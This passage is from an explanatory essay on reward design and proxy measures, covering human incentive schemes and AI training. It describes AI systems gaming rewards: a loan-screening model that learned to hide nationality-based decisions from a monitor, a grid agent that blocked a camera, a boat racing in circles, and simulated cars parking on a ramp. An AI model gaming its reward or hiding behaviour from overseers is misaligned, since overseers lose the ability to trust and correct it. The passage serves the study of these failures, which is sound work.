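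Another option is to test more things openly, though adding tests may soon stop helping. Harris and Liu (2021), in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, found that broadening the measures noticeably changed some schools' ratings, but each added measure contributed less because schools that do well on one tend to do well on others. Those correlations come from existing records, so they may understate the value of an extra measure when teachers have a reason to neglect what it covers. In Chicago, for example, science and social studies scores levelled off or fell after the city began judging schools on reading and maths.

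None of the teacher trials described here compared a disclosed test with a secret one, so the case for secrecy rests on theory and indirect evidence such as the Kenyan results. In Kenya, the charity also gave separate exams, which had a different format and carried no reward. Teachers still coached for the official exam, but the separate exams showed that little of the gain carried over.

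## Rewarding steps or results: maternity clinics and mathematics models

A designer who doubts every available measure of results can instead reward the steps taken towards a result. This is called a *process reward*, and a reward for the result itself is called an *outcome reward*.

The courier firm could pay its drivers for messaging ahead, ringing the bell and waiting a minute at the door. Drivers control all of these steps, so their pay would no longer depend on who is at home. But a driver could complete the steps without making delivery more likely, for example by sending the message too late to be useful. A driver who knows that the woman next door takes in parcels would also earn nothing for asking her. An outcome reward leaves drivers free to use such knowledge. But it also pays more for a street of pensioners than for a street of office workers, so drivers who can choose their rounds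 will choose the pensioners, the same cream-skimming as at the training agencies.

### Two contracts for the same kind of work

In 2013 the Indian state of Karnataka had 144 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, although about nine in ten births took place in medical facilities. *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that offered private maternity doctors in the state's rural areas one of three contracts, chosen at random.

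| Contract | Doctors | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 38 | The share of recommended care that patients received during pregnancy, at the birth and afterwards |
| Outcome | 53 | Low rates of heavy bleeding after birth (postpartum haemorrhage), sepsis and pre-eclampsia, and no deaths among newborns |
| Control | 44 | Nothing beyond small payments for taking part, which all three groups received |

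All the doctors received the same guidelines from the World Health Organization and the Indian government. Each contract could pay up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), just over 15% of a specialist's salary. The outcome contract paid 850 rupees for each percentage point by which a doctor's haemorrhage rate fell below 35%. For care at the birth, the process contract paid 750 rupees for each percentage point of recommended care above 65%.

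Luck affects the outcome payment much more than the other payment, even though these two rates look similar. The researchers surveyed about 21 mothers per doctor. If a doctor's true haemorrhage rate is 35%, the rate among 21 mothers has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points from chance alone, which is worth nearly 9,000 rupees. Because doctors are paid for good luck but not charged for bad luck, the doctor can expect about 3,500 rupees without preventing any haemorrhages. The outcome contract also paid 15,000 rupees if no newborn died. At the state's average of 25 deaths per 1,000 births, a doctor has a 59% chance of seeing no deaths among 21 babies.

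The researchers relied on mothers' answers in interviews 7 to 20 days after the birth. Doctors had a reason to misreport their results, and earlier studies had shown that medical staff who judge blood loss by eye underestimate it by about a third. Nurses had first watched 150 deliveries and recorded what was done, to help find questions that mothers could answer accurately. The doctors did not know which questions would determine their pay.

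In the control group, 36.5% of mothers had a haemorrhage. The process contract lowered this rate by 8.4 percentage points (23%) and the outcome contract by 7.4 points (20%). Chance could easily explain the difference between the two contracts. Neither contract significantly changed the rates of sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn death. Doctors had little room to improve these outcomes. Nearly all already wore gloves, which help prevent sepsis, and pre-eclampsia develops during pregnancy, when women generally see someone else.

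The journal version, *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021), also reports comparable falls in haemorrhage. *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, a summary from 3ie, one of the trial's funders, instead reports a 28% fall under the process contract and no effect under the outcome contract. The summary may come from an earlier analysis of the data. The papers are the better guide because they describe their methods in much more detail.

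It is less clear how the process contract worked, because overall scores for the five areas of care it rewarded did not rise. The researchers then looked separately at a few steps closely related to bleeding, an analysis they had not planned. In the control group, 29% of doctors stocked injectable drugs that reduce bleeding, and the share was about seven percentage points higher under each contract. That would explain why the two contracts had similar effects, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main results.

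A process reward fixes the method in advance, so it can only be as good as the designer's knowledge of which steps work. One of the other steps, massaging the mother's abdomen after the birth, illustrates this. Doctors on the process contract were seven percentage points more likely to do it, while the outcome contract had no significant effect on this. Indian guidelines from 2009 included massage, but by 2012 the WHO had stopped recommending it as standard practice.

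### Cost, skill and neglected babies

The average payment was 56,812 rupees under the outcome contract and 13,850 under the process contract. In an early draft of *The Costs of Asymmetric Information in Performance Contracts* (2016), Mohanan, Miller and colleagues attribute this fourfold difference to the extra pay doctors need for bearing risk.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The doctors did not negotiate their contracts, so the payments do not show how much they would have demanded for bearing risk. The researchers chose the rates and thresholds in advance, and different thresholds would have produced a different ratio. The 2019 paper warns that a less generous outcome contract might have achieved the same health gains for less money. Even so, the calculation above shows that an outcome contract can easily pay for luck, particularly when payments cannot fall below zero.

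In theory, the outcome contract should suit skilled doctors better. A doctor who wrongly believes that a drug has little effect on bleeding has little reason to stock it under an outcome contract, but she stocks it under a process contract because the contract pays for it. A doctor who knows more than the guidelines, however, can use that knowledge only under an outcome contract.

The results loosely fit this theory. Under the outcome contract, doctors with advanced training in obstetrics had haemorrhage rates nine percentage points lower than doctors without it (11 points in J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*). The two groups did equally well under the process contract. The better-trained doctors were also 36 percentage points more likely to report trying new strategies under an outcome contract than with no reward. But just 53 doctors had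 outcome contracts, and the abstract of the 2021 paper concludes only that the better-qualified ones "may have performed better".

The outcome contract also seems to have led doctors to give new mothers less advice on caring for their babies. Doctors on the process contract, which paid for this advice, did not cut back. The bonus for avoiding newborn deaths was supposed to prevent such neglect, but including an outcome in a contract protects it only if agents think they can affect it. Many doctors thought newborn deaths depended mostly on what families did at home, and about 35% named them as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve. In the two-action model's terms, doctors believed that *k* was small for newborn survival and larger for haemorrhage, so they moved their effort to haemorrhage.

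Doctors could also have raised their scores by sending high-risk women elsewhere. The researchers had warned that they would cancel the contract of anyone who did this. They surveyed about 75 households around each clinic to check, and found no sign of it. Women treated in each reward group had a predicted risk of complications 6 to 9 percentage points higher than women in the control group, based on their age, education, birth history and other characteristics. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that better care attracted women at higher risk. If so, the haemorrhage figures understate the contracts' benefit.

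### When surgeons could choose their patients

Selection was a bigger problem when two American states published death rates after heart bypass surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' rates in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states paid no bonuses, but a surgeon with a poor rating could lose patients and reputation.

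Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they counted only the illnesses in the patients' records. Two patients may both have diabetes on file, while the surgeon can see that one is much frailer, so turning the frail patient away improves the surgeon's adjusted rate. A cautious surgeon might do the same even if the adjustment were right on average, because results for very ill patients vary more, and a few unlucky deaths could put the surgeon at the bottom of the list.

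Selection of this kind can make surgery look safer while more people die. In an invented example, 100 healthier patients all have surgery, with a 2% risk of death. Surgery would lower the risk of death for each of 100 sicker patients from 20% to 10%. The official records do not show which group a patient belongs to.

| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients who have surgery | 100 | 50 |
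| Deaths among all surgery patients | 12 of 200 | 7 of 150 |
| Published death rate | 6% | 4.7% |
| Deaths among sicker patients refused surgery | 0 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 12 | 17 |

Several early studies of New York reported large improvements, but they counted only patients who had surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, instead followed elderly heart-attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had a bypass. Surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack, so they cannot change this group by selecting patients. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

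After publication, bypass patients in the two states were healthier, as measured by the hospital care they had needed in the previous year, which fell by about 4–5% relative to patients elsewhere. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such fall. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year also rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, entirely among people who had not been in hospital the year before.

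The sicker patients' rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. They were also less likely to have angioplasty, which reopens a blocked artery without open surgery, so the change did not simply shift them to a different treatment. The evidence on deaths is weaker. One version of the analysis found an increase of 0.8 percentage points among sicker patients, and another found no significant increase.

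Publishing the ratings made seriously ill heart-attack patients more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to help them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that, in the short run, the ratings did more harm than good. Their conclusion assumes that nothing else changed the treatment of heart patients in the two states at the same time. When they used only New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland for comparison, the increase in hospital spending was no longer significant, but sicker patients still did worse. The study also ends too soon to show whether surgeons eventually improved.

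Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the ratings had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Outcome rewards therefore led to selection in New York and Pennsylvania but apparently not in Karnataka. Most bypass operations are planned, so a surgeon has time to refuse, whereas a woman in labour needs help at once. The Karnataka researchers also looked for selection and threatened to cancel contracts over it. The two cases suggest that designers should worry most about outcome rewards when agents can choose their cases and nobody tracks the people they turn away.

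### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A language model in training cannot refuse hard mathematics problems, so the designer does not have to worry about it selecting easy ones. But an outcome reward can still reinforce faulty reasoning, because a model can make mistakes and still reach the right answer.

Suppose we ask a model how many eggs are in a box with two rows of two. The model adds the number of rows to the number of eggs in each row and answers four. The answer is correct, so an outcome reward makes the whole solution more likely, including the mistaken addition. Given a box with three rows of four, the model may then answer seven. Further training on varied problems will usually correct such a crude error, but subtler ones can survive if they seldom change the answer.

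Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, were the first to thoroughly compare the two kinds of reward on math word problems. They used GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems that were difficult for language models at the time. To apply an outcome reward, they had a model write many solutions to each problem, kept those that ended in the right answer, and trained the model to write more like them. The simplest process method was to train the model to imitate full solutions written by people.

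They also trained *graders*, separate models that score a solution step by step. One kind learned from final answers alone, so every step counted as good if the answer was right. The other learned from human annotators, who marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A grader could pick the best of 96 attempts at a problem, or its scores could serve as the reward in further training.

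The table shows how often the chosen solution had the wrong answer, and how often a solution with the right answer contained faulty reasoning.

| Training | How the best of 96 attempts was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
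| Reward for right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward from an answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reward from an answer-trained grader | Answer-trained grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

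In the first two rows, the outcome and process methods produced almost the same share of wrong answers, but faulty reasoning was nearly twice as common under the outcome reward. This matters to a pupil trying to learn from the solution. A designer who checked only answers would miss the difference and see little reason to pay for written solutions.

The figures for faulty reasoning are rough. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if it included only mistakes that both annotators found, and 31.7% if it included every mistake that either one found. Small differences, such as 3.4% versus 3.8%, therefore mean very little.

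The most surprising result is that the grader trained only on final-answer labels gave scores that agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with those labels. A likely explanation is that checking the work so far is a good way to predict whether an unfinished solution will end correctly. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be particular to their problem set.

### Why step-graders lost favour, and what came next

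A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) tested step-graders on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Annotators labelled about 800,000 steps. When choosing among 1,860 attempts at each problem, a grader trained on these labels picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. This was strong evidence that step-graders can choose well among finished solutions, but the paper did not test whether they remain reliable when a model is trained to raise their scores.

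The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against using step-graders that way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a widely used reasoning model. An early version of the model was rewarded mainly for correct final answers, as judged by fixed rules, with a small reward for format. Its success rate on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek rejected step-graders for three reasons: single steps in general reasoning are hard to define, intermediate steps are hard to check without expensive human labels, and a learned grader is open to reward hacking, so it needs repeated retraining. The outcome reward also had drawbacks, since the early version often mixed languages and was hard to read.

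*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) attributes much of the gaming of step-graders to the way training adds up the step scores. Suppose a solution has three sound steps that score 0.9 each and one bad step that scores 0.1, for a total of 2.8. If the model adds three harmless steps that restate the problem, also scoring 0.9 each, the total rises to 5.5 without any improvement in the mathematics. Cheng and colleagues instead value a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the example stays at 0.1 however much padding the model adds. A model could still score well with bad steps that the grader misses.

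DeepSeek later returned to grading the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a grader for whole mathematical proofs, which may have no final answer to check. The grader could be rewarded for giving a proof the correct overall mark while pointing to errors that did not exist, so it too could reach right answers through wrong reasoning. The researchers therefore added a second check on whether the reported errors were real.

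### Rewarding each step by a forecast

The methods so far differ in what they reward, but it also matters how far back a reward reaches. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system's early steps receive credit for rewards that come later. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for successive steps, the credit for the first step, leaving aside any discount for delay, is

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

This is how a system learns to plan, but it also teaches the system to set up a shortcut in one step and collect the reward in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. Their method, from Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It gives the first step a credit of

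r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what actually follows. The system can still learn to take steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they should.

In one of their experiments, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten text. A second model monitors the rewrite and penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the decision labelled correct, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The designer wants decisions that ignore nationality, but the measure rewards decisions that match the labels, so using nationality is a shortcut.

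Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to use nationality without mentioning it. In one pair of applications, identical except that one woman was Welsh and the other English, the rewrite described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably but described the English applicant's as leaving very little disposable income. The model then accepted or rejected applicants according to the tone of the rewrite. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting its decisions.

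Farquhar and colleagues then trained the model with MONA, using the same rewards. The monitor's score served as the forecast for the rewriting step, which no longer received credit for the final decision's reward. A slanted rewrite therefore earned no extra reward, and the model did not learn to produce one. The model's score was close to the best possible without nationality, and switching the nationalities made no difference.

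In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The model probably avoided naming nationalities because of its earlier training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but weaker evidence that pressure from the monitor caused it.

The forecast must also not depend on real results. In another version, the researchers judged each rewrite by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and checking whether the decision was correct. The slanted rewrites returned, because their tone also affected the fixed copy's decisions. Human forecasters could cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well each rewrite would do, traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on it, and the overseer would unknowingly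 reward the shortcut.

The process contract in Karnataka worked similarly, since the guidelines were medical experts' forecast of which steps would help. It also had the same weakness, as the abdominal massage shows. If the overseer's forecast is wrong, the agent learns the wrong step, and no later result corrects the mistake.

### What MONA gives up

In the loan experiment, the designer wanted the lower score because the extra points came from using nationality. In other tasks, a lower score may mean worse performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

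They explored the trade-off in a small simulated grid, in which a program was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the task when a block falls in. If the program first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can score twice. With accurate forecasts, a program that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single block, as intended. With less accurate forecasts, the program sometimes needed credit from several steps ahead to complete the task. When it received credit from far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera. A designer with imperfect forecasts may therefore have to accept some risk of gaming to get useful work, although in this grid a middle setting usually achieved the task without gaming.

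MONA also does not prevent shortcuts that fit within a single step, such as a flattering answer that wins a user's approval. The designer has to make each step small enough to judge, and very capable systems may do a lot of harm in one small step. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They also warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, because the system may learn to hide its behaviour from the monitor.

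## Simulated agents trained on slightly wrong rewards

The program that learned to block a camera in the block-pushing task is one of many simulated agents that have found shortcuts. In the best-known case, a program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, from a reward based on points. The designers wanted it to finish the race, but power-ups also earned points, and the boat spun in circles collecting them instead of following the track. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case for OpenAI in 2016, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recounts it.

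Simulations can help researchers learn how common such shortcuts are and whether better agents take them more often, which one game cannot show. They help because a simulator's builders can calculate both the outcome and the measure in every run. The Labor Department could never do that for its trainees. Researchers call the outcome the *true reward* and the measure the *proxy reward*.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

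Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the first systematic study of the problem. They used simulations of highway traffic, Covid-19 policy and insulin treatment for diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine proxies, each wrong in one of three ways:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too lightly.
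- *Ontological error*: the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- *Wrong scope*: the proxy covers too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, which differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour.

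They also tried three other kinds of capability, each in one simulation. With longer training in Riverraid, the true reward first rose and then fell. Finer control over the cars lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, while the proxy stayed about the same. More accurate information about infections had a similar but slight effect in the Covid simulation. These results are consistent with those on network size, but the tests were much narrower.

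### The car that stopped on the ramp

The traffic simulation shows most clearly how a small error in the reward can produce a large shortcut. Cars on a ramp must merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls only the acceleration of a few automated cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars.

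Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so nobody on the highway had to slow down. In the invented example below, 20 cars are on the highway and one automated car is on the ramp. Every car has a kilometre to travel, and a car that stops waits ten minutes.

| What the ramp car does | Speed of highway cars | Its own speed | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey time |
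|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges clumsily | 28.0 m/s | 25 m/s | 27.9 m/s | 35.9 s |
| Merges smoothly | 28.2 m/s | 25 m/s | 28.0 m/s | 35.7 s |
| Stops on the ramp | 30.0 m/s | 0 m/s | 28.6 m/s | 60.3 s |

The agent can do little to raise the proxy, average speed, by merging well, because even a skilful merge changes the other cars' speed only slightly. But it fully controls whether its own car moves. If it stops, the average loses only that one car's speed, which cannot fall below zero, and 20 other cars go faster. Journey time has no upper limit, so the ten-minute wait dominates the true measure. In the two-action model's terms, *k* is small and *s* is large.

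The sudden change matters for safety because a researcher who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging and no sign of trouble. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending a past trend is not enough to predict when an agent will begin to exploit a proxy.

### How wrong the rewards were

In four of the nine cases the faulty proxy did no measurable harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so greater capability raised both rewards. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane safely at the start of the level.

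In other cases it is debatable whether the agent did anything wrong. The proxy reward in the Covid simulation included health and the economy but left out political consequences. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might resent strict rules when there are few visible infections, but some health officials would call it good policy.

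In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that total costs rose. A later study, discussed below, roughly swaps these roles, with health as the true reward and cost as the flaw in the proxy. In such experiments, "misalignment" means a conflict between two formulas the researchers chose. The results are most persuasive when almost everyone would accept the researchers' choice of true reward, as with the parked car.

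Pan and colleagues found that the proxy usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even where the agent went on to do badly. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent tested, once early in training and once when the proxy was at its highest. It was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy.

### Can any proxy be safe?

These experiments leave open whether a better proxy would have been safe. Skalse and colleagues approached the question with a strict definition. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

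J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

This means the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. It never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy includes. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

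The safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads, while another always cleans the kitchen. The coin-tossing policy scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. The kitchen policy scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. When the agent may choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on the fact that average reward is a weighted sum,

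J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Random policies allow small changes in these frequencies in every direction that the environment permits. If the two rewards weight the frequencies differently, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other. Baker's angle between measure and outcome leads to a similar conclusion, since any angle above zero leaves room for a mistake.

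The result holds even among policies that are close to the best on the proxy, or that almost never act at random. It assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, because whenever the policies on the list differ in behaviour, at least one useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

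The theorem guarantees that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but training may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues point out that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that policy badly. They call their own definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the definition more practical by applying it to only two policies, a reference policy and the one that does best on the proxy.

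### When a partial list of goals destroys value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimising a flawed proxy is certain to do harm. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world that all draw on the same limited resources, but the agent's reward includes only some of those features.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values.

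| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, increasing the proxy is useful because the system has done little to increase revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good. The last step adds only 0.14 to the proxy and removes two points of diversity and well-being.

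Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value will eventually fall below any level one cares to name, under these conditions:

- More of any feature is better but uses up resources.
- A large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing benefits and rising costs are typical reasons.
- At least one feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.
- The agent goes on optimising until the proxy is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.

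In the table, the features stop at zero, so the loss stops too. A system that began with all four features at 1 would have ended better off, with a true value of 14.1 instead of 4. The last condition is the furthest from ordinary practice, since developers can stop training. But they would have to stop near the middle of the table, while the proxy is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The agent could leave every feature outside the proxy unchanged, which guarantees that gains in the proxy are real gains, but this is hard without a full list of the features. Alternatively, the designer could revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always includes the features that currently matter most. The guarantee then holds only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and does not waste what it takes from other features.

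### The multitask model applied to AI evaluation

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim that reward hacking is a structural result of optimisation, not a bug that developers can fix. In their adaptation of Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, an AI system's work has *N* qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, but the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among all *N*, with diminishing returns on each.

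The designer gives quality *i* a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight rᵢ. Training leaves the system acting as if it had these weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it does not

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the system's objective values the work much as the designer does, and near 1 it includes only the reward. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above 0 and *K* is below *N*, the system puts too little effort into the uncovered qualities as a group and produces less value than it would if it divided the same effort ideally. Their stronger result, that the system neglects every uncovered quality, requires the qualities to respond to effort in similar ways.

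This shows there will be some loss, but it may be tiny. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its true weight, and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort. The loss is then about 0.1% of the ideal when λ is 0.1, 5% when it is 0.5, and 23% when it is 0.9. The loss is also measured against an ideal that no designer can reach, and a system could fall short of it and still be far better than it was before training. The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh helped even in unrewarded subjects because teachers did more work overall, which a fixed effort budget rules out.

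Wang and Huang also argue that hacking grows without bound as systems gain tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so an evaluation budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the pairs.

The shrinking share is plausible, but the growing harm does not follow from Wang and Huang's model. With ten equally important qualities, λ at 0.5 and everything else as before, the loss is about 5% of the ideal value when five qualities are evaluated and 3.5% when one is. When none are evaluated, there is no loss, because the system has no reason to favour any of them. The argument therefore does not prove that more tools make hacking worse, though they may well do so in practice, for instance by offering more shortcuts. Wang and Huang suggest a useful test of the claim, which is to give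 the same model more tools and see whether the qualities that nobody evaluates get worse.

### Comparing with a reference policy

In the theorems so far, a proxy is judged across every possible policy or against an ideal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from how people choose proxies in practice in *Correlated Proxies*. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a measure that works well for it. In ordinary driving, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times.

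Their definition therefore begins with a *reference policy*, such as a model of human driving. A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Courty and Marschke's before-and-after test checks for a fall in correlation, whereas this definition requires a fall in true reward.

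This explains the odd result for the merging task. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation when they compared whole runs by their own agents, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one in moments of human-like driving. The two formulas can agree or disagree depending on whose behaviour is used to compare them.

A proxy can be unsafe even if its correlation under the reference policy is high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward that combines a real sign of quality with a spurious feature, and gives a case in which training on this reward lowers quality even though it had looked predictive. One simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used has a similar flaw. A robot waters tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

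In an invented version, each moment of watering earns 1 on both rewards and each idle moment earns 0 on both. A moment in the sprinkler earns 2 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The reference policy waters 60% of the time, is idle 39% of the time and is in the sprinkler 1% of the time. Under this policy the correlation between the rewards is 0.92, but the policy that does best on the proxy stays in the sprinkler and never waters anything.

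### A penalty for going to unfamiliar places

The parked car and the robot in the sprinkler both do something that the reference policy rarely does. Laidlaw and colleagues measure such departures with the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²). For each combination of situation and action, they divide the share of time the new policy spends on it by the share the reference policy spends on it. They then average this ratio over the new policy's time and subtract 1 to get χ², which is zero when the two policies behave alike.

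Let *G* be the rise in true reward over the reference policy and *P* the rise in proxy reward. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) · (P − √((1 − r²)χ²))

A gain on the proxy therefore guarantees a real gain only if it is large enough relative to how far the policy has moved. To account for this, the designer can reward the proxy minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²) (unrelated to Wang and Huang's λ). The table applies the penalty to the tomato example.

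| Policy (watering / idle / sprinkler) | Proxy | χ² | Proxy minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (60% / 39% / 1%) | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Waters more (90% / 9% / 1%) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Stays in the sprinkler (0% / 0% / 100%) | 2.00 | 99 | 0.04 | 0 |

The sprinkler ranks first by a wide margin without the penalty. Adding the penalty moves the policy that waters more into first place, and the formula guarantees that that policy's true reward is at least 0.19 above the reference.

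Developers of language models use a penalty to keep a trained model close to its starting point, and this penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in longer tasks it should instead compare the situations that the policies reach. In their diabetes simulation, the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes, and the proxy reward falls as it gives more insulin. An agent that gives slightly too little each time looks almost the same as the reference policy at any single dose, but over many doses the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a gain in true reward.

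They also prefer χ² to the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a situation goes from 10 times as common as under the reference policy to 1,000 times as common, the ratio rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. KL therefore penalizes an agent relatively little for going to extremes.

The table shows the true reward in their experiments, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs. The language-model task has no separate figure for situations because the two comparisons are equivalent when a chatbot writes a single reply.

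| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Covid | Diabetes (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
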